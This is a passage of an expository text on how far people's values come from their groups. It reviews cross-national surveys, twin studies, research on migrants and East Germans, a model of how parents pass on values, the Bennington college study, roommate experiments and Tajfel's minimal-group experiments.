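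The share of variation that lies between countries is much larger for some other subjects. In Fischer and Schwartz's data, it was about a quarter for the importance of being devout. In *Progressing Discourse from “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) analysed answers to 243 survey questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries. On average, 31 per cent of the variation in views about sexuality lay between countries, and 26 per cent for religion, but only 9 per cent for science and technology. Countries also differed little over the qualities people want in children, and hardly at all over the importance of family. Even on the questions that divided countries most, the share was less than half. Many of these questions concern attitudes to particular matters rather than lasting standards. Still, nationality seems to account for far more of the variation in views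 about God and sex than in most of what Schwartz calls values.

Economists have found a similar pattern with different measures. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about patience, risk, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours and to punish unfairness. To measure patience, interviewers offered a hypothetical choice, such as 100 euros today or 107.50 in a year. If the person chose the money today, the next question offered more for waiting, and if she chose to wait, it offered less. The sums were in proportion to local incomes. Average preferences differed substantially between countries, but the differences between people within countries were larger.

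Falk and colleagues infer that individual characteristics matter more than national borders. That goes slightly too far, since differences between people in one country may come from groups such as their churches, classes and regions. Palikot and colleagues repeated their analysis with 791 regions and 3,524 towns and villages and found the same topics to be the most and least divisive. This suggests that national borders did not create the pattern, but two people in the same town can still belong to very different groups.

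Careless answers also inflate the variation within countries. If half of V(within) in the two-country example is error, the difference between the countries accounts for 0.04/0.54 of the true variation, or about 7 per cent rather than 4. This is a concern when a survey has only one question per value, as in the data Hanel and colleagues used.

A small share of the variation can still matter. Suppose the two countries vote on a law enforcing respect for elders, and people support it if they score above 4.2 for conformity. The law fails in the first country with 42 per cent of the vote and passes in the second with 58 per cent. Everyone in the second country must then live under it, including the minority who voted against it, even though country accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in what people value. Extreme views also differ more than averages do, with about 2.3 per cent of people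 scoring above 6 in the first country and 5.5 per cent in the second. Falk and colleagues found that national averages are correlated with national outcomes. More patient countries are richer, for example, and countries whose people are readier to take revenge have more frequent armed conflicts, though the causes could run either way.

### Whether people measure themselves against their neighbours

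Surveys might understate the differences between countries because people rate themselves by local standards. A woman who visits her parents twice a week may say a dutiful person is "not like me" if everyone around her visits daily. Someone in another country who visits once a month may tick "very much like me" because her friends visit only at Christmas. If two countries' true averages are 4 and 5, and people shift their ratings toward the overall average of 4.5 by half their country's distance from it, the survey will show averages of 4.25 and 4.75, a gap of 0.5 instead of 1. The share of variation in ratings that lies between the countries would then fall from 20 per cent to about 6.

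Fischer and Schwartz considered this effect, along with national habits in using rating scales, and ruled out both as explanations of their results. Other evidence supports them. If people always rated themselves against local standards, countries should look alike on religion too, and they don't. A choice between 100 euros now and 107.50 later also depends less on local standards than a question about how patient one is. Falk's team combined both kinds of question for most preferences and still found more variation within countries than between them. This evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A person may be able to answer a question about God without comparing herself with her neighbours, but "helpful" means little to her until she has some idea of how much help is normal.

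People in two countries may also agree about a value word but differ on what it covers. To examine this, Hanel collected people's examples of values in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and found some meaningful differences between the countries but more variation within each one. Schwartz's circle also fits some places better than others. In some clusters of countries, the answers line up along one dimension, from concern for others and conservation to self-enhancement and openness to change.

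A society can express values in its rules, as Oyserman notes, and surveys of individuals also miss these. A country's inheritance law may favour the eldest son long after most people have stopped thinking it should. The average of private ratings would then be a poor guide to the group's values, though it would still give a good idea of how many members disagree with them.

### What twin studies measure

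Families might explain much of the variation in values within a country, even if nationality explains little of it. Parents and children have similar values, but parents pass on genes as well as opinions. Twin studies try to separate the two. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds grow up in the same family, according to a popular article in Massive Science about twin research on politics.

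The standard calculation divides the variation in a value into three parts that add up to 1: *a* for genes, *c* for the environment that twins share, and *e* for everything else. If genes have simple additive effects, the correlation between identical twins is

*r*(identical) = *a* + *c*,

and the correlation between fraternal twins is

*r*(fraternal) = *a*/2 + *c*.

The heritability, *a*, is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, or *a* = 2(*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)). Suppose that scores for tradition correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. Genes then account for 40 per cent of the variation, the shared environment for 5 per cent, and everything else for 55 per cent.

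This estimate assumes that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, and this adds 0.05 to their correlation, the true genetic share in the example is 30 per cent, not 40, because the formula doubles the difference between the two correlations.

The design also assumes that couples do not choose each other for their values. But devout people often marry each other, as do people with similar politics. If couples resemble each other partly for genetic reasons, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes. If the twins shared 55 per cent instead of 50, the same correlations would imply that genes account for 44 per cent of the variation and shared environment for less than 1 per cent. Ignoring the resemblance between couples therefore leads to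 an underestimate of genetic influence, unlike a mistaken assumption about how people treat twins, which leads to an overestimate.

Genes can also affect values through other people. If a village priest picks tall boys to help at the altar, and they become devout as a result, a twin study would find that devotion is heritable, because height is, although the boys learned all of it in church. A high heritability therefore does not rule out the causal claim, since the genes may have their effect through the group. A major goal of the Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins, which includes 1,657 families, is to study such links between genes and environment, mainly in parenting (Vertsberger, Abramson and Knafo-Noam, 2019).

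Adoption studies avoid some of these problems, because adoptive parents supply a home but not genes. If the values of parents and children correlated at 0.30 in biological families and 0.10 in adoptive ones, the home would explain the 0.10 and genes the other 0.20, unless adoption agencies had placed children with families like their birth families. Since a child gets only half of her genes from each parent, the 0.20 would imply a heritability of about 40 per cent. However, adoptive homes tend to resemble each other. If none of the homes in a study is very poor or chaotic, the study can't show how such homes affect a child's values.

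### What twins' values have in common

*Values in Middle Childhood*, by Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, cites evidence that children have value priorities well before adolescence, when theories of value development often assume values form. These theories also often treat family and culture as the sources of values. Knafo and Spinath's *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, the first study of genetic and environmental influences on children's values, examined 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Its results suggested that genes contribute to differences in children's values. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam later studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins.

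A larger study also included parents. According to the abstract quoted in the blog post *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017), its researchers collected ratings of eight core values from 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Parents and children resembled each other mainly because they shared genes. But the largest source of differences in values was the environment that family members do not share. The researchers found less evidence that families make their members alike by teaching them values.

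*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed every published twin study of values and grouped the results by the four ends of Schwartz's two axes. It too discusses a possible conflict between the twin findings and theories that children learn their values from their families.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because the shared environment in twin studies covers only what makes twins *alike*. If a father's lectures on duty persuade one twin and drive the other to rebel, his influence counts as unshared, even though he shaped both children's views. Many group influences also count as unshared, since twins may have different friends, sit in different classes and later join different parties. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that growing up in one home gives children the same values, but it leaves open how much a person's values come from groups outside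 the home.

The estimate for unshared environment also tends to include measurement error, so part of it may reflect seven-year-olds describing their values inconsistently rather than any effect of their environment. Applying these results to adults would also be rash, because adults have had decades to choose their own company.

### What variation can tell us about the epiphenomenal claim

Evidence about nations and families counts strongly against a crude version of the epiphenomenal claim, in which group membership settles what people value, so knowing a person's groups would be enough to know her values. People within a country differ in their values far more than countries differ from one another, and even identical twins raised in the same home have different priorities. A defender could apply the claim to smaller groups, such as a circle of friends, but might then have to keep narrowing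 the group until it contained only one person.

The more careful version of the claim depends on whether differences in values within a group predict behaviour, since people could differ in how much they praise honesty and still cheat equally often. Falk and colleagues have some of the best evidence on this. Within countries, and even within regions of a country, more patient people were more likely to save and had more education, while people willing to take risks were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. The links were similar in almost all the countries.

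Fischer and Schwartz measured values and Falk's team measured preferences, so the Falk findings support theirs only indirectly. Martin and Lembo would also doubt that such measures explain anything, because they object to inferring a value from the conduct it is supposed to explain. This objection has some force against the altruism measure, which includes a hypothetical donation. If people who say they would donate also report donating, we learn little about why they donate. The objection has much less force against the findings that choices between hypothetical sums of money predict education and that attitudes to risk predict smoking. Falk's team chose their questions because the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money, not to predict who smokes.

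Something else, such as wealth or a stable childhood, might still make people both save and say they are patient. So these results are evidence that values affect behaviour, but they don't prove it.

Twin studies are even less able to decide the matter. They estimate how much of the variation between people comes from genes and how much from environment, so they cannot explain a value that everyone holds. In a village where everyone speaks only Quechua, a twin study of which language people speak would find no genetic or environmental influence, although every child learned the language from other people. The same could be true of the values that most people put first. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or near-representative samples from 13 nations, teachers from 56 nations and students from 54. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction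 were consistently the most important values, and power, tradition and stimulation the least. The rankings in 83 per cent of the samples correlated at 0.80 or more with the average ranking. Human nature may explain this agreement. But perhaps every society needs people to look after each other and teaches its children accordingly, in which case the values on which groups differ least would still come from groups.

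Heritability can also change without any change in people's genes. In the earlier example, genes accounted for 0.40 of the variation and environments for 0.60. If a government gave every child the same schooling and this halved the environmental variation to 0.30, the genetic share would rise to 0.40/0.70, or 57 per cent. That rise would not mean that the value had become more natural or that schools had lost their influence over it.

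For the same reason, heritability within a population cannot explain a difference between populations. If the two countries with average conformity scores of 4.0 and 4.4 had the same mix of genes, and schools in the second raised every child's score by 0.4 by teaching obedience, twin studies would find the same heritability in both countries, say 40 per cent, even though the schools caused the whole difference. A genetic difference could also produce a gap of 0.4 without changing the heritability in either country, so twin studies within each country could not distinguish the two explanations. To do that, researchers need to study people who live in a different country from their ancestors.

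## Children of migrants and East Germans after reunification

A woman in Boston whose father came from Italy lives under the same laws and looks for work in the same labour market as a neighbour whose father came from Sweden. If the two women still differ in the way that Italians and Swedes differ, Boston's laws and wages can't be the reason. The difference must come from something their fathers brought with them, and such comparisons don't rule out genes.

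Researchers cannot assign people a culture at random. Lonati, Lalive and Efferson (2024), in *Identifying culture as cause*, count the study of migrants among the designs that try to approximate random assignment. They also warn that a treatment has to be well defined. "Resting" might cure a headache, but it could mean closing one's eyes for a few minutes or spending two days in bed, and culture is much less well defined than rest. Economists therefore usually replace nationality with one number that describes the country of origin, such as the share of its women who work, and test whether it predicts what migrants or their children do elsewhere.

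### Work and children among American women

Fogli and Fernandez (2009), in *Culture*, used this method to study 6,774 married women aged 30 to 40 in the 1970 census who were born in the United States to fathers from 25 other countries. For each woman, they looked up how many women in her father's country were in the labour force and how many children women there had on average, both in about 1950. Both numbers partly reflect a country's economy. Wages in Italy in 1950 were no reason for a woman in Boston to stay at home in 1970, but Italian beliefs about what a wife should do could still have influenced her.

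Fogli and Fernandez compared women in the United States who lived in the same metropolitan area, were similar in age and education, and had similar husbands. Women worked 0.072 more hours a week for each extra percentage point of female employment in their father's country. A difference of one standard deviation between countries, about 12 points, corresponds to 52 minutes a week. The association was larger for fertility. Women had 0.22 more children for each extra child per woman in their father's country, so women with fathers from a country where women had 4.5 children would have a little under half a child more than those with fathers from a country where women had 2.5.

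Gay (2023), in a replication also titled *Culture*, rebuilt the data and got nearly the same results. Correcting some errors in the original changed little. For example, the original gave Filipino women 7.29 children, but he found 3.14 in the United Nations source. He then repeated the analysis on two other samples from the same census, each as large as the first and drawn from the same population. The fertility result held in both, but the estimates for work were less than half as large as in the original sample, and he could not distinguish them from zero.

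When Gay pooled all three samples, a total of 20,266 women, ancestry did predict hours of work, at 0.045 hours per percentage point. But the original estimate was higher than about 95 per cent of the estimates he got from 1,000 random samples of the usual size, drawn from the pooled data. Only 53 per cent of those estimates were significant, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. A researcher using another sample might well have concluded that culture has no effect on women's work.

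There is good evidence that ancestry affects family size, but the evidence that it affects working hours is weaker than readers might expect from such a famous article. Both findings are also about behaviour, which may not reflect a woman's own values. She may have four children because she values a large family or because her mother-in-law pressures her.

### Migrants' support for redistribution

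Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, studied an attitude instead, and followed migrants to many countries rather than one. The European Social Survey asked people in 32 countries whether the government should reduce differences in income, on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The sample included 6,249 migrants who had been born in one of these countries and lived in another. Luttmer and Singhal estimated the equation

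support(migrant) = β × average support(natives of birth country) + personal characteristics + country of residence.

The last term absorbs everything that people in one country share, including its taxes, inequality and political climate, so the regression in effect compares a Turk and a Dane who both live in Germany. If people supported redistribution only when they stood to gain from it, β would be zero once income, education and employment were held fixed.

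They estimated β at 0.34, which means that if natives of two countries differ by one point on the scale, migrants from those countries who live in the same place differ by about a third of a point. The estimate was 0.26 with no personal characteristics included and 0.29 with 459 control variables, so it does not depend much on the choice of controls. When the birth country's average was one standard deviation higher, the migrant's own support was 0.11 standard deviations higher. Household income had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction.

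These effects are modest. Age, income, education, country of residence and the other basic controls explain 10.0 per cent of the variation in migrants' answers. Adding the average opinion and the wealth of the birth country raises this to 10.6 per cent. Most of the disagreement among migrants is therefore between people with the same origins, just as most of the variation in ultimatum offers lay within groups.

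Luttmer and Singhal tested whether migrants' countries of origin influence how they vote or only how they answer surveys. They scored each political party by how much its native voters supported redistribution. Migrants from countries that favour redistribution were more likely to vote for parties with higher scores. The coefficient was 0.11, compared with 0.18 for the stated opinions of the same 2,328 voters. The sample is smaller than ideal because only 46 per cent of the migrants were both eligible to vote and chose to.

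A migrant might also be slow to learn how the new country works. Someone who grew up where only the well-connected got rich may go on assuming, for a few years, that the rich around him are well-connected. But the effect survives among people who had lived in their new country for more than 20 years, as these estimates of β show:

| Migrants | β |
|---|---|
| In the country for 20 years or less | 0.48 |
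| In the country for more than 20 years | 0.26 |
| No children in the household | 0.28 |
| Children in the household | 0.43 |
| Few compatriots in the country | 0.19 |
| Many compatriots in the country | 0.68 |

The fall from 0.48 to 0.26 suggests that a migrant's views move towards those of the new country, but the two figures come from different people. Those who arrived decades ago left a Turkey or Poland that was different from the one surveyed, which would also weaken the link.

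Luttmer and Singhal also studied 4,632 people living in their country of birth who had at least one parent from another country. The coefficient for this group was 0.23 for each point of difference in the average of the two parents' countries. More than half of them had one native parent, which halves the difference they could inherit. The mother's country seemed to matter slightly more than the father's (0.16 against 0.12), but one can't conclude from the data that mothers have more influence.

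### How parents and strangers pass on a value

Economists who study how children acquire values often start from a model that Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published in 2001. In the model, a proportion *q* of adults hold value *i*, such as a duty to support one's parents, and the rest hold a rival value *j*. Each child has one parent. Parents with value *i* pass it on directly with probability *d_i*, and parents with value *j* do so with probability *d_j*. Otherwise, the child copies a randomly chosen adult, who holds *i* with probability *q*.

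A child of an *i* parent therefore ends up with *i* with probability

*d_i* + (1 − *d_i*)*q*,

since she either learns it at home or fails to and finds it outside. A child of a *j* parent can get *i* only from outside, with probability (1 − *d_j*)*q*. Weighting the two kinds of children by their numbers gives the proportion in the next generation:

*q′* = *q*[*d_i* + (1 − *d_i*)*q*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d_j*)*q*.

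Multiplying this out and cancelling leaves

*q′* = *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*d_i* − *d_j*).

If a fifth of adults hold *i*, and parents who hold *i* succeed in teaching their own value 60 per cent of the time while parents who hold *j* succeed 20 per cent of the time, then the share of the next generation holding *i* is *q′* = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.264. About half of the young people who hold *i* have parents who hold *j*, so they learned the value from someone other than a parent.

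The proportions change only if one group's families succeed more often than the other's in passing on their values. If both groups succeed equally often, the proportions stay the same, whether families nearly always succeed or never do. A stable value in a population is therefore not evidence that parents are passing it on.

Minority parents have more reason to teach their values at home. A daughter will almost certainly pick up her mother's value without being taught it if 99 per cent of adults share it, but almost certainly won't if only one per cent do. If a share *q* of adults hold the value and teaching succeeds at rate *d*, teaching raises the child's chance of sharing it by *d*(1 − *q*), which is *d* × 0.01 in the majority's case and *d* × 0.99 in the minority's.

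Suppose a parent gains *V* if the child shares her value, and teaching with success rate *d* takes effort *cd*²/2, so that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. If *q* is the minority's share of the population, the best choice is *d_i* = (*V*/*c*)(1 − *q*) for a minority parent and *d_j* = (*V*/*c*)*q* for a majority parent. With *V*/*c* at 0.75 for the minority and 1 for the majority, a minority of 20 per cent produces the success rates in the example, 0.6 and 0.2. As the minority grows, its parents put less effort into teaching and majority parents put in more. The proportions stop changing when the minority reaches 43 per cent, even though the majority cares more about passing on its value. In the conformist model of the sharing village, by contrast, a custom that only a fifth of people followed would have died out.

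Some of the evidence fits this account. Migrants with children in the household keep more of their birth country's views than those without, and Luttmer and Singhal suggest that parents who want to pass on a culture become more attached to it themselves. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since one might have expected children to bring the new country's ideas home from school.

The evidence about group size fits the model less well. With the numbers above, children of the minority should keep its value 75 per cent of the time if the group is one per cent of the population and 71 per cent of the time if it is ten per cent, because parents in the larger group leave more of the work to others. Luttmer and Singhal found that migrants with many compatriots around them kept far more of their home country's views than those with few, rather than slightly less. The pattern among migrants' children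 was similar, though mostly too weak to be statistically significant. The model could explain this if a big community makes teaching easier, through its churches, clubs and weekend schools, but then being a minority would be only part of what decides how hard parents try.

The model has a single value that a child either has or lacks, but real families don't pass everything on at the same speed. British women of Pakistani and Bangladeshi descent have a first child at a rate close to that of other British women, while the rate was higher among migrants from those countries. Yet the descendants' overall fertility is still relatively high, according to the studies reviewed in *Partnership and fertility trajectories of immigrants and descendants in the United Kingdom*. So one generation changed whether and when women became mothers, but did not remove the difference in family size. Höhn, Kulu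 and colleagues found in *Childbearing Across Immigrants and Their Descendants in Sweden* that the children of migrants were also moving away from the first generation's pattern. They had first and second births at lower rates than other Swedes, which is hard to describe as either keeping the old culture or adopting the new one.

The influence of the country of origin on whether women work seems to fade faster in Europe than in America. *Language distance and labor market integration of migrants* cites a 2023 study by Bredtmann and Otten, who found that migrant women worked more if they came from countries where more women worked, but that this pattern did not persist into the second generation. Together with Gay's results, this finding makes working hours a poor example of an inherited value.

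At the other extreme, Barilla and Bhargava (2026), in *Ancestral Origins of Environmental (In)attention*, report a pattern that goes back centuries. They used a survey in which 157,142 people in 78 countries rated how much they resembled someone who thinks it important to look after the environment. This question is close to one of Schwartz's portraits, so it measures a value more directly than hours of work do. They used language to match people to ancestral groups, then looked at the climate those groups lived in between 1600 and 1920. Concern for the environment was highest among people whose ancestors had lived in either a very regular or a very erratic climate, and lowest in between. The pattern was nearly the same among children of immigrants, which suggests that it does not come only from the weather where people now live.

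Their explanation is that adapting closely to the climate helped people where it was steady, and preparing for disasters helped where it was erratic, but neither helped much in between. But many steps separate a reconstructed temperature record from a survey answer, and a people's language is correlated with many other parts of its history. The influence was also weaker where the present climate differed from the ancestral one, so even on this account, how much people keep of the old lessons depends on where they live now.

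### Germany under two systems

Like migrants, East Germans brought an old culture to new institutions, but most of them did so without moving. Germany split into a communist East and a capitalist West after the Second World War, and from 1990 the two halves again had one government and one set of laws. If forty years of communism had changed what East Germans wanted, that change should have lasted after the communist state ended.

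Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that, after reunification, people who had lived in East Germany favoured redistribution and an active state more than people who had lived in the West did. The difference was shrinking, and they calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

Luttmer and Singhal accept that living in East Germany changed people's preferences, but they point out that the cause could have been official indoctrination, a culture that grew up among people under communism, or something else about the East in those years. The treatment is again badly defined, which matters here because a schoolteacher who drilled children in socialism and a neighbour who shared scarce coffee may have instilled quite different values, and the survey answers could still look the same.

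In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) raised the more basic objection that the two halves were not alike to begin with. Social and economic data from before the war already show differences along the later border. The occupying armies also treated the two sides differently, and about a fifth of the East's population fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

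That last fact can create a difference in values without changing anyone's mind. Suppose East Germans in 1949 gave redistribution an average of 3.5 on a five-point scale, exactly like West Germans, and that the fifth who later fled had an average of 2.5. Those who stayed would then average (3.5 − 0.2 × 2.5)/0.8, or 3.75. Researchers who arrived in 1990 would find a gap of a quarter of a point and might put it down to communist schooling, though nobody had learned anything. (The figures are invented. The real refugees may have differed from their neighbours by much less, or in other ways.)

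Eastern and western regions already differed before Germany was divided, when they shared one government. A gap between them under common institutions after 1990 is therefore not in itself evidence that communism had a lasting effect.

An old regional difference is a harder way to explain the convergence, because there would be no particular reason for the gap to start closing after reunification. But the convergence also has several possible causes, since younger people were replacing older ones and easterners were adjusting to new jobs, new risks and new newspapers. The German case supports the view that a political system can change what people want, but it is much weaker evidence about how large that change was.

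Even an unbiased estimate of communism's effect on East Germans' stated values would not show whether they had internalised those values. Most of them kept the same neighbours, colleagues and relatives after their government fell. An old man in Leipzig who says that the state should provide jobs may believe it, or may be repeating what the people around him have always agreed on. A study that followed easterners who moved to a western town where hardly anyone shared their past would be more informative.

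### Selection, discrimination and the neighbours who came too

Migrants do make that kind of move, but by choice, and those who leave are unlike those who stay. Gay notes that researchers have criticised the whole method for this reason. Some kinds of selection would make culture look *less* important than it is. If Danes who dislike high taxes move to low-tax countries and Danes who like them move to high-tax ones, they will already agree with their new neighbours, and their birthplace will explain little about their views.

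Selection would exaggerate the effect of culture only if migrants from countries whose natives favour redistribution also had some hidden reason to favour it, such as poor prospects that don't show up in their income, education or employment. This would have to be true wherever they moved. Luttmer and Singhal got similar results when they left out migrants from formerly communist countries, and when they looked only at the 15 countries that made up the European Union before 2004. They admit that they can't rule out selection on traits they did not observe. Still, migrants to Luxembourg and migrants to Estonia probably left home for different reasons, and the same hidden trait would have to explain the views of both groups.

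Discrimination could also produce results like these without any inherited values. If employers turn away women with Mexican names, those women will work fewer hours and may have more children, and a researcher could mistake this for Mexican culture. Women of Mexican descent do affect the fertility result. When Gay left them out, the estimate fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant, but it stayed large when he left out women of Chinese or Italian descent.

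Another finding casts doubt on discrimination as the whole explanation. When Fogli and Fernandez put the fertility rate and the female employment rate of the father's country into one equation, the fertility rate still predicted how many children a woman had, but the employment rate did not. It is not obvious why disadvantage alone would make family size track the old country's birth rate so closely. The two effects were not fully separate, since women with ancestors from high-fertility countries also worked slightly less.

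Similarly, migrants who expect unfair treatment might support redistribution because they expect to need it. Luttmer and Singhal held fixed whether people had ever been unemployed for more than a year, but not whether they feared being turned down for the next job. The effect of the birth country was larger for groups whose members more often described themselves as ethnic minorities, which fits both strong cultures and bad treatment. (That difference could have been chance.)

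Bowles's test asks whether a value outlives the setting that produced it. The most serious difficulty for the test is that migrants often bring that setting with them. A Turkish man in a German city may have Turkish friends, a Turkish café and a Turkish television channel. The estimates of 0.68 for migrants with many compatriots and 0.19 for those with few suggest that much of what looks like an inner standard depends on the people around them. Some of the difference may come from people with strong attachments choosing to live near each other, but this is a little less likely because the researchers measured compatriots across a whole country rather than a neighbourhood.

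But 0.19 is still above zero, and migrants with few compatriots still lean towards the views of the country they left, as do those who left more than 20 years ago. The voting results also support this, because relatives can complain when a migrant never visits but can't see how she votes, although Luttmer and Singhal did rely on what people told an interviewer about their vote. Some of what migrants learned at home therefore seems to pass the test, as a preference about policy that presumably rests on some value.

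The second generation passes a slightly different test, which is whether people keep a value after leaving their parents' home. A woman born in Boston to Italian parents never left Italy, so her family size can't show that a value survived emigration. She acquired the value in her parents' home. If she has a husband and a household of her own by her thirties and still wants the size of family her mother wanted, she has kept the value after leaving, unless her mother lives so close that she is still in much the same setting.

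We can't tell from any of these estimates how many people have internalised a value in this way. A coefficient of 0.26 could mean that every long-settled migrant keeps about a quarter of the difference between the old country and the new, or that about a quarter of them keep all of it and the rest now think like their neighbours. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before they left and again many years later.

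## Bennington students and voters who follow their party

To find out whether a group changes its members' values, researchers would ideally question the same people before they join, while they belong and long after they leave. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb came close to doing this at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont where he started teaching in 1934. His students came from rich and mostly conservative families. They arrived during the Depression at a college with hardly any conservative teachers, and many of the students moved to the left.

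### What happened at Bennington

Newcomb published his results in *Personality and Social Change* (1943). In the 1936 presidential election, 62 per cent of first-year students backed the Republican, Alf Landon, about the same proportion as their parents. Only 15 per cent of third- and fourth-year students backed him, although about 60 per cent of their parents did. Another 30 per cent of these older students preferred the Socialist or the Communist candidate.

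All the students were choosing in the same election, so the national mood can't explain the gap between class years. Newcomb also followed individual students through college, and he rejected the explanation that conservative students were more likely to drop out. He gave similar tests at two other colleges, Williams and Skidmore, where new students and seniors differed much less.

Lectures don't seem to have been the main cause. Sherif and Cantril, in *The Psychology of "Attitudes"*, note that students moved in a liberal direction whatever courses they took, in a community where liberal attitudes carried more prestige than conservative ones. Converse, in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, a memoir of his colleague, adds that the students who changed most were the most involved in college life and the most respected by their peers. Involvement may have changed their politics, or students who took up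 the approved opinions may have become popular. Newcomb was also part of the environment he was measuring. He had joined the Socialist Party before he came to Bennington, and he helped organise political groups among the students.

Some students resisted. A few conservative seniors had a small circle of friends and hardly noticed how liberal the college was. Others noticed but kept their parents' views as their standard. Newcomb later used the term "reference group" for such cases, meaning a group that a person measures herself against or takes her attitudes from, whether or not she belongs to it. Hyman, who had coined the term, insisted in *Reflections on Reference Groups* (1960) that researchers must find out which groups a person uses this way, and not infer it from where she lives or studies. Students who lived on the same corridor could have different reference groups.

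Many students may have resisted the college's influence. *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), a set of notes from a politics course, summarises a later analysis in which 60 per cent of the women from conservative families stayed Republican, while 90 per cent of those from liberal families stayed liberal. This is hard to reconcile with the 1936 figures, unless the analysis included new students or many women voted against Landon and still called themselves Republicans. Even so, it is a reason to doubt the popular story that the college converted nearly everyone.

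Newcomb went back to the same women around 1960, when they were middle-aged. About 60 per cent of them preferred Kennedy to Nixon, far more than one would expect among wealthy women of their generation. Converse calls the stability of their views impressive, and says it was as clear among those who had changed at college as among those who had arrived liberal. Newcomb, Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen organised a third round of interviews in the 1980s. In 1984 almost three quarters of the women preferred Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan, who won 49 of the 50 states.

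They seem to have internalised what they learned at Bennington. However, Newcomb found that women who stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends, so they had rebuilt part of the college setting around themselves. Their values may have led them to choose this company, in which case the values were not just a product of it. But the follow-ups don't show whether a woman who had married a conservative banker and moved to a conservative suburb would have kept her college politics.

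The students' age may also help explain Bennington's influence. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys that questioned the same people several times between 1956 and 1980. They found that people's political attitudes were most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less open afterwards. A group may therefore influence someone at 19 in a way that it would not at 40.

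### Peers whom nobody chose

Newcomb did not assign students to Bennington at random, and families who picked an experimental college may have had daughters who were ready to change. A better comparison would be with people who nearly joined the group but didn't. The sociologist Doug McAdam made such a comparison when he traced 330 people whom organisers had accepted for the 1964 Freedom Summer project, a campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Of these, 212 went and 118 withdrew. The two groups had given similar answers on their application forms, yet those who went were more politically active for many years afterwards, and the most active were those who kept in touch with other volunteers. Because the project was dangerous, though, those who withdrew may have differed in courage from those who went, even if their opinions were similar.

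Colleges that assign roommates by lottery avoid this problem. Strother, Piston and colleagues (2021) state their result in their title, *College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology*. In an earlier study, *Empathy or Antipathy?* (2006), Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues found that white students randomly assigned a Black roommate in their first year were more likely to support affirmative action later. These effects are much smaller than the changes Newcomb saw at Bennington, but they come from a single roommate rather than a whole college.

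Meluzzi (2024), in *The College Melting Pot*, studied entire classes. The proportion of women in the labour force ranges from 29 to 67 per cent across Italian provinces. More than half of students leave their home province for university, so women from provinces with high and low rates end up in the same classes. Meluzzi used data on 1,572 two-year master's programmes and compared women who entered the same programme in different years. The mix of home provinces in a programme can vary from year to year, largely by chance. If five of a woman's twenty female classmates came from the province with the highest rate instead of the one with the lowest, the average rate across her classmates' home provinces would rise by 9.5 percentage points.

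A year after graduation, an increase of one standard deviation (8.33 points) in this average had raised women's weekly hours of work by 3.3 per cent, or about 70 minutes for someone who works 35 hours. It also raised the proportion of women in full-time jobs by 1.9 percentage points and women's monthly earnings by 3.7 per cent. These effects equalled 33 to 41 per cent of the gaps between men and women in the same outcomes. Male classmates had no such effect on women, and classmates' origins did not affect men's careers.

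These effects are large for two years of shared classes, but hours of work are not values. Meluzzi looked for the reasons in a survey that students must answer before they graduate. Women with more classmates from egalitarian provinces cared less about flexible hours and about whether a job was useful to society. This is a change in what they wanted from work, though caring about flexible hours is closer to a preference than to a lasting standard.

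She also found that women learned facts from each other. In a survey at one large university, women from provinces where few women work expected fewer job offers and a larger share of part-time ones. After spending time with classmates from elsewhere, they had expectations closer to those of their classmates. Differences in these beliefs explained about a fifth of the gap between the two groups in willingness to accept part-time work. A woman who turns down a part-time job because she has learned that full-time ones are easy to find has changed her plans without changing her values.

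The influence also went only one way. Women from traditional provinces moved towards their egalitarian classmates, but women from egalitarian provinces did not become more traditional when their classmates were. Conformist transmission predicts that the majority should influence both groups, so Meluzzi concludes that conformism was not the mechanism. Her result fits better with women learning from classmates who knew more about the job market, although it could also mean that people give up reluctantly held habits more easily for an egalitarian standard than for a traditional one.

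### Social identity and the minimal group

Psychologists most often use social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, to explain why people cheer for a team or defend a party. Learning facts does not obviously explain this behavior. According to the theory, people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, and they want those groups to compare well with others. A person who thinks of herself as a member of a group forms an idea of what a typical member is like, and then attributes those characteristics to herself. If she thinks typical members value loyalty to parents, she will come to see herself as valuing it too.

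Tajfel designed his experiments to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group. In the first, published in 1971, he and his colleagues asked 64 schoolboys in Bristol to estimate how many dots appeared on a screen. They then told each boy that he was in a group of those who had guessed too high or too low, but they had assigned the groups at random. In another experiment, they asked 48 boys which paintings by Klee and Kandinsky they preferred, and again assigned them at random to groups supposedly based on their answers. The groups never met and had no shared history, and the boys did not know who else was in theirs.

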